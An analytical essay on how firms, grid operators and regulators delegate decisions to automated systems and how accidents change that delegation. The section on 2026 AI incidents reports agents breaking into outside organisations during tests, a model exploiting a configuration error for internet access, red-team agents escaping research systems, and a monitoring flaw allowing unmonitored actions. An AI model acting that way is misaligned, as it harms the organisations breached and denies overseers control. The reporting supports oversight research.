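Individual deployments show AI's authority more clearly than surveys do. Banks, for example, have used neural networks to score card payments for fraud since the 1990s, and their systems decline suspicious payments without asking an employee. A shopper at the till can't wait for a review, just as a short circuit on a power line can't be left until an operator responds. Both decisions are useless if they come late, and people delegated both to machines early.

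Companies have automated customer service more recently. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of its customer service chats, including refunds and returns. That figure overstates the assistant's authority, because some chats, such as those about a due date, require no decision. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that the drive to cut costs had hurt quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

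Walmart let a chatbot from Pactum negotiate with suppliers within limits it set. According to a 2022 account in *Harvard Business Review*, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers in a Canadian pilot. Walmart had too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with them all, and about a fifth had been on standard terms. The chatbot mostly did work that nobody had been doing, which made it easier to accept than one that replaces a buyer's judgement.

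In insurance and hiring, a system's authority can depend on which answer it gives. Lemonade, an online insurer, pays some claims automatically, but it said in 2021 that it never lets AI reject one. Employers do roughly the reverse, using software to reject some applicants but leaving people to decide whom to hire. A 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture found that almost half of the companies surveyed used software to filter out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months.

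Both choices make sense for the organisation. An insurer that wrongly pays a small claim loses a little money, while one that wrongly refuses a claim may face a complaint or a lawsuit. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant seldom finds out. In terms of the delegation rule, each organisation automates the answer whose errors harm it least, regardless of the harm to the other person.

| System | What it does | Step on the scale of authority |
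|---|---|---|
| Card fraud screening | Declines suspicious payments | Acts within limits |
| Shopping in ChatGPT, as introduced in 2025 | Places an order once the user confirms it | Acts after approval |
| Klarna's assistant | Answers customers, handles refunds and returns | Acts within limits |
| Pactum at Walmart | Agrees terms with suppliers | Acts within limits |
| Lemonade, paying a claim | Pays some claims at once | Acts within limits |
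| Lemonade, refusing a claim | Leaves the refusal to an employee | Advises at most |
| Filters on job applications | Remove applicants before anyone reads them | Acts within limits |

These cases show that some ordinary firms let software decide alone. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because the fraud models and hiring filters are much older and simpler. Companies also publicise their successes, so a list like this can't show how common such systems are.

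### When checking takes longer than the work

When AI drafts work faster than people can check it, unchecked work piles up. The best data on this come from software development, because programmers' tools record each stage of production.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. This avoided comparing adopters with people who were quietly using AI too. For developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, the gains shrank at each stage:

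- Commits, or saved bundles of changes, rose by 180%.
- Pull requests rose by about 150%.
- The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%.
- Releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. Code and human work are both necessary, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. A simple version, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

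output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Tripling the code raises output to 1.24, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it to 1.26. If the code tripled and people also did twice as much work, output would be 2.31.

The 30% may understate the gain, because a team that publishes a new version every month makes twelve releases a year no matter how much each one contains. Reviewing is also only part of the human work, which includes deciding what to build and launching it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the app stores they examined but no increase in total use of new apps, so some of the extra software may not have been worth releasing.

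The formula implies that a review queue slows output and adds to the pressure to delegate. While the review stays, it limits what a firm gains from AI. But the more the AI produces, the more the firm gains by removing or automating the review.

### A company that stopped reviewing everything

One software company went through both stages in less than a year. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

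The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The company reviewed a smaller share by hand:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

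People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no colleague reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because both the total and the unreviewed share tripled. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

When the queue for human review was at its peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests that got a substantive human review took more than about 114 hours from start to finish, compared with 63 hours before the surge. In 2026 the figure was still around 73 hours. The delays for pull requests as a whole fell because more of them skipped that queue.

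An unreviewed pull request doesn't always mean that AI acted alone, because the developer who gave the agent its task may have read the code. In that case, the company dropped only the review by a second person. He et al. can't tell how often that happened. The automatic approvals transferred authority more clearly, since software gave permission that a colleague used to give.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to a disproportionate number of fixes. These measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in two years, so the company may have been right to drop the reviews, or it may not yet know how useful they were. Most firms would probably move more slowly than this company, which paid for unlimited AI tools and had set a public target.

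Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), they said the volume and quality of AI-written code made reviewing more work, which can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI reviewers did not find it easier to keep up, so automating review may relieve the pressure only if the firm also lets people skip their own reviews.

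Outside software, most firms don't yet have a backlog of AI work waiting for human approval. Executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week don't produce more drafts than their staff can read, and a retailer with one chatbot has little to approve. These firms may give AI little authority because they use it little. If so, their caution doesn't show that they would resist delegating once AI did more of the work, which weakens the slow-diffusion argument, since it treats today's caution as a guide to later behaviour. Heavy use would still have to come first, though, and the surveys show it arriving slowly.

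### Would fast diffusion look different yet?

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so firms have had about four years with generative AI and less than two with reliable agents. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Under the Census Bureau's 2025 survey wording, the share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months. If adoption follows a standard S-shaped curve and every firm eventually adopts AI, half of US firms will use it around the end of 2028, and the climb from 10% to 90% will take about nine years.

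That is faster than "decades" suggests, but it describes the shallowest kind of use, and one year of data is too little to determine the shape of the curve. Narayanan and Kapoor have long objected to inferring speed from such figures. In their 2025 essay, they rejected a comparison with personal computers, which took three years to reach 20% adoption, because it ignores how many hours people use each technology and how much more a computer cost. The surveys since then support their point about hours.

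This reading makes their thesis hard to test with adoption surveys, because they can call high use shallow and cite low use as evidence of slow diffusion. The claim that organisations must change before they benefit is easier to check, and the evidence supports it. McKinsey's most successful respondents were about three times as likely as the rest to have fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI and took nine months to double. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Steam-age factories similarly gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them.

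But the software company changed its habits in months, including the practice of having people review each other's code. Even when organisational change is necessary, it doesn't have to take decades, at least in a firm whose managers want it and whose product is easy to alter. A chain of warehouses or hotels may have far more to rebuild.

Measuring how much authority organisations give AI should show whether diffusion is slow or fast sooner than measuring use does. Suppose large organisations typically let agents act without approval in some part of their work one year after they begin scaling them. Most of the 27% that were scaling agents in mid-2025 would already allow this. If they typically wait fifteen years, almost none would. McKinsey would report the same 40% for 2026 in both cases, but a survey of those organisations on which actions still need a person's approval would produce very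 different results.

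## What accidents do to delegated authority

After an accident, an organisation that has let a system act alone can go back to having a person approve each action. It can also automate more if people proved too slow, or a government can create a new body whose approval is required. If organisations usually returned decisions to people after accidents, serious AI failures would usually lengthen the delegation lag, even in industries that had delegated quickly.

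### The blackouts of 1965 and 2003

On the evening of 9 November 1965, a protective relay disconnected one of five lines carrying power north from a hydroelectric station near Niagara Falls in Ontario. The line was not faulty, but in 1963 engineers had set the relay to trip at a flow well below what the line could carry. The station's operators did not know this. By 1965 the evening flow had grown enough to reach the setting. The other four lines overloaded and disconnected within about three seconds, their power surged into New York State, and the network broke up. Some areas had no electricity for 13 hours.

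Utilities responded to the blackout by installing much more automatic load shedding, because operators had proved too slow to cut off customers by hand. They also bought control-room computers, which gave operators a better view of the network and left them the decisions. Although a closed loop had started the blackout, utilities did not require operators to approve breaker openings. Utilities in the Northeast formed a regional reliability council within about two months. NERC followed in 1968 as a voluntary body that could recommend practices but not fine anyone for ignoring them.

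The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in a control room that had such computers. That afternoon the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working, with no warning on the operators' screens. The regional coordinator's state estimator was also out of use for most of the afternoon, partly because an engineer had fixed a data problem and forgotten to restart the program's automatic schedule. Three major lines sagged into trees over 36 minutes. FirstEnergy's operators received telephone calls from worried people but did not grasp how weak their network had become. Just before 4:06 pm, a relay disconnected a fourth line that was overloaded but had no short circuit. The failures then spread too fast for anyone to stop, and about 50 million people lost power.

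In its final report of April 2004, the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland before the fourth line failed could have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators could have ordered this, but they didn't know they needed to. The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines.

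In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards, and the first ones took effect in June 2007, 46 months after the 2003 blackout. Utilities that break them can face fines of up to $1 million a day. The standards require certified operators with clear authority to act in an emergency. A standard that federal regulators approved in 2010 also forbids relay settings that would interfere with an operator's attempts to relieve an overload. The blackout therefore returned a little authority to people, but relays still open breakers without an operator's approval.

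### The Iberian blackout of 2025

In Spain, the trouble was that most wind and solar plants lacked automatic voltage control, a closed loop that engineers knew how to build. A plant with this control measures the voltage and corrects it by adjusting its reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that builds up electric and magnetic fields without doing lasting work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage.

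Many Spanish renewable plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, keeping their reactive power proportional to their output regardless of the voltage. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, traces this to a 2014 royal decree that allowed them only limited support of this kind. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that at a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for every unit of output. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power, and the voltage rises.

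On 28 April 2025, this happened to a network whose voltage was already high:

1. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW.
2. At 12:32:57, protective equipment disconnected plants near Granada that had been absorbing 165 megavars, which raised the voltage further.
3. Nineteen seconds later, plants producing another 1,650 MW began to disconnect, each one making the voltage worse for its neighbours.
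4. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding worked but could not stop a collapse that came from high voltage.

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had shunt reactors that could absorb reactive power, but its staff switched them by hand. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, says that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32 and that there was no time to connect the rest. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel's full report concludes that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic control by generators and other fast equipment could have limited the voltage rise. The operators also couldn't see in real time how far the plants' reactive power fell short of what the network needed, according to pv magazine.

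Spain had thus automated the protection of individual plants much more fully than the control of the voltage they shared. Better voltage control by renewable plants would probably have helped, but the investigation does not show that it would have prevented the blackout. ENTSO-E found no single cause. Some conventional plants did not meet the requirements for controlling voltage and faced no penalty, and many protection settings were wrong for the system's needs.

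Marina Serrano, who heads the association of Spain's large utilities, told a parliamentary inquiry that an earlier rule change could have made the blackout less severe, according to El Correo de Andalucía's *Las grandes eléctricas reconocen "desajustes" entre la regulación y el despliegue renovable* (2026). This view suits her members, which own many of the conventional plants. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British research centre with less at stake, also lists the missing requirement among the main failures and suggests that the case shows the danger of slow governance.

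### What the wait cost Spain

The rule change had been pending for almost four years. CNMC (2025), the Spanish regulator that had to approve the change, gives the dates up to June 2025, and *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) gives the later ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Red Eléctrica proposes a new voltage-control service |
| July 2022 | A trial begins, which shows that renewable plants can adjust to the voltage efficiently |
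| March 2024 | Red Eléctrica submits a revised proposal |
| 28 April 2025 | Blackout |
| 12 June 2025 | CNMC approves the rule |
| 17 March 2026 | The first plants start following real-time instructions |
| 30 October 2026 | 15 of a possible 32.5 GW have qualified |

CNMC had reasons to take its time, since it doubted that the first proposal complied with European market law and wanted evidence of what each technology could do. It had opened its final consultation in November 2024, so it might have approved the rule in 2025 even without the blackout. But it approved the rule 45 days after the blackout, and it acted even faster that autumn. When Red Eléctrica warned on 29 September of new voltage swings, CNMC approved urgent changes within three weeks, as its *Resolución de 20 de octubre de 2025* (2025) records.

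The accident did much less to speed up installation. Nine months passed between the rule's approval and the first real-time service because each plant has to pass Red Eléctrica's tests. A year and a half after the blackout, less than half of the eligible capacity had qualified. In July 2026 CNMC raised the payments and added a simpler option for plants without a real-time communications link, according to El Español's *CNMC modifica procedimientos de operación para incentivar que las renovables participen* (2026). The delegation lag, counted from the start of the trial in July 2022, was about three years and eight months for the first plants and has not ended for the others.

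Meanwhile, Red Eléctrica has kept the voltage steady by running more gas plants. This precaution had cost €783 million by August 2026, according to El Periódico's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones la 'operación reforzada' tras el apagón* (2026). Spain's main employers' group estimated that the blackout itself cost the economy about €1.6 billion. Together, these costs come to about €2.4 billion, not counting any harm to people.

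CNMC expects the new service to cost around €145 million a year in variable payments if 70 GW of plants take part. If the rule had been certain to prevent the blackout, it would have paid for itself if such blackouts happened about once every 16 years. If it had only a 50% chance of preventing one, they would have had to happen about once every eight years. Europe had never had an overvoltage blackout before, so a regulator in 2024 could reasonably have expected them to be rarer than that.

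The waiting still looks like a mistake. Much of the €145 million is a transfer from customers to plant owners, not a loss to the country, but automatic control also saves money on ordinary days by replacing gas plants. The trial had already shown that the method worked, and ENTSO-E (2026) describes the remedies as technologically deployable. The waiting has not ended. Red Eléctrica's head of operations says that the costly precautions continue because there is still no national rule on how much the voltage may fluctuate.

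Spain shows how easily a gatekeeper can overlook the risk of waiting. The accidents that a delayed system would have prevented are hard to count until a very large one happens, whereas people can see when a newly approved system causes an accident.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society can and must regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they arise. This is their reply to the worry that AI will get dangerous authority before anyone regulates it. Their example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, after which regulators put new curbs on trading.

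That afternoon a US fund manager used a program to sell share-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, published in September 2010, the program set its selling rate by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many other traders' systems stopped trading. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% from the previous day's close. Prices began to recover after an automatic mechanism at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and the Dow regained most of its loss within the hour.

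Five weeks later the SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. Price bands replaced these pauses from 2013. Exchanges had used market-wide circuit breakers since the 1980s, so regulators were extending a tool they already understood. They left the programs free to trade and gave another automatic system the authority to stop them.

Knight Capital, a large US share broker, failed on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software update. A technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending orders without registering that they had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made over four million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Other firms had to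 rescue Knight within days, and it merged with a rival the next year.

The SEC's rule requiring automatic checks on orders had been in force for a year when Knight's accident happened. The rule failed to prevent it because Knight had not applied it properly, and in October 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it. In 2014 the SEC adopted another rule, which set standards for exchanges' computer systems but did not cover most brokers.

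People did not take trading back after either accident. Haynes and Roberts, economists at the futures regulator, found in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2015) that an automated system was on at least one side of about two thirds of share-index futures trading between late 2012 and late 2014. The exchanges also had to revise the trading curbs after 24 August 2015, when the price bands triggered almost 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds whose prices then became harder to work out.

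### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In each case, the agents were already working without approval for each action, and the technical limits around them failed.

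Both developers stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

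OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also resumed using the models internally after the 11-day pause, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

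During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved how it monitors agents and shuts them down. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing, which doesn't rule out a route that would take more effort.

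METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety organisation, published their own findings on 22 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

After the pause, OpenAI's agents could again work without approval for each step, but within tighter limits. OpenAI had decided when to stop and when to resume, whereas Cruise could not restore its own permits.

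The incidents also did not stop developers from giving customers' agents more authority. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code accounts on 14 August, two weeks after disclosing the break-ins. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because a coding agent with a classifier checking its commands poses a different risk from a model asked to attack computers. But if accidents made developers generally reluctant to delegate, August would have been a natural time to postpone the change.

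### Do accidents give decisions back to people?

| Accident | What failed | Main response and delay | Authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast blackout, 1965 | A relay with too low a setting | Voluntary council (NERC), under 3 years | More automatic load shedding, better-informed operators |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | Alarms and operators' awareness | Mandatory standards, 46 months | Relays still act alone, operators have clearer emergency powers |
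| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Voltage control, some of it manual | Rule in 45 days, first use in under 11 months | More plants adjust voltage automatically |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Interacting trading programs | Automatic pauses, 5 weeks | Programs trade, other programs can stop them |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A software update | Fine, 14 months | Programs trade |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Limits around the agents | Pauses of days or weeks | Agents act alone inside tighter limits |

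None of these accidents led people to go back to approving each action. When operators had been too slow, engineers automated more. When operators had lacked information, they got better tools and, after 2003, enforceable rules as well. When software had run out of control, regulators or developers put automatic limits on it. Accidents created or strengthened gatekeepers more often than they returned decisions to the operator on shift.

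Famous accidents may give a biased picture of how accidents affect delegation, because most happened in systems too fast for anyone to approve each step. Less publicized reversals of delegation, such as those in the paper company's control rooms and probably at Bonneville, are easier to miss. Accidents may also discourage delegation elsewhere without leaving a record, as when a manager reads about Knight Capital and leaves a feature switched off.

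### When a curb can wait for the first failure

The Flash Crash suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because the damage was contained. A five-second pause helped to stop the fall, and the financial system was still working the next morning. Much of the damage was also reversible, as exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level minutes earlier. A blackout is less reversible, because utilities can restore power but can't give back the time people lost. If an agent copies private data out of a company, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Waiting until after the first failure to add curbs means accepting whatever harm that failure does, even if it can't be undone.

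To respond to an accident, regulators also need some attribution, though not a full explanation. Five years after the 2010 flash crash, US prosecutors charged a trader working from his parents' house in London with placing deceptive orders that had contributed to it, and researchers still disagree about how much he mattered. The SEC had been able to act within five weeks of the crash because a price band limits an extreme movement whatever its cause. It did need to know where the harm was occurring and who could install the limit, which was easy because all the trades passed through a few exchanges.

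The response must also come before similar accidents have happened too many times. Suppose a new use of AI causes one serious accident a year, and a curb would prevent them all. A curb imposed five weeks after the first accident allows 0.1 more accidents on average. One that takes 46 months, as mandatory grid standards did after 2003, allows about 4. If use doubles every year and accidents rise in proportion, the same 46 months allow about 19. Slow regulators can therefore cope if the technology spreads slowly, as it would under the normal technology thesis, but they do much worse if authority spreads fast.

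Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that regulation could be harder if adoption were too rapid for regulators to intervene in time, but in 2025 they had seen no such adoption in consequential tasks. Claude Code's 18-month move to acting by default is only a partial counterexample, because most of its work is easy to undo. Their essay also recommends gathering evidence before harm occurs. Spain had done that with its trial, but its regulator still hadn't approved the rule when the blackout happened.

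The 2026 incidents could be attributed largely because the developers kept records. Since it began reviewing its agents' past behaviour, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by those agents. Some of these organisations might otherwise never have noticed the activity or traced it to an AI developer. The monitoring flaw that METR and Redwood found is therefore especially serious for an approach that relies on learning from accidents. If agents can keep their actions out of the records, earlier failures may go unnoticed before one is detected.
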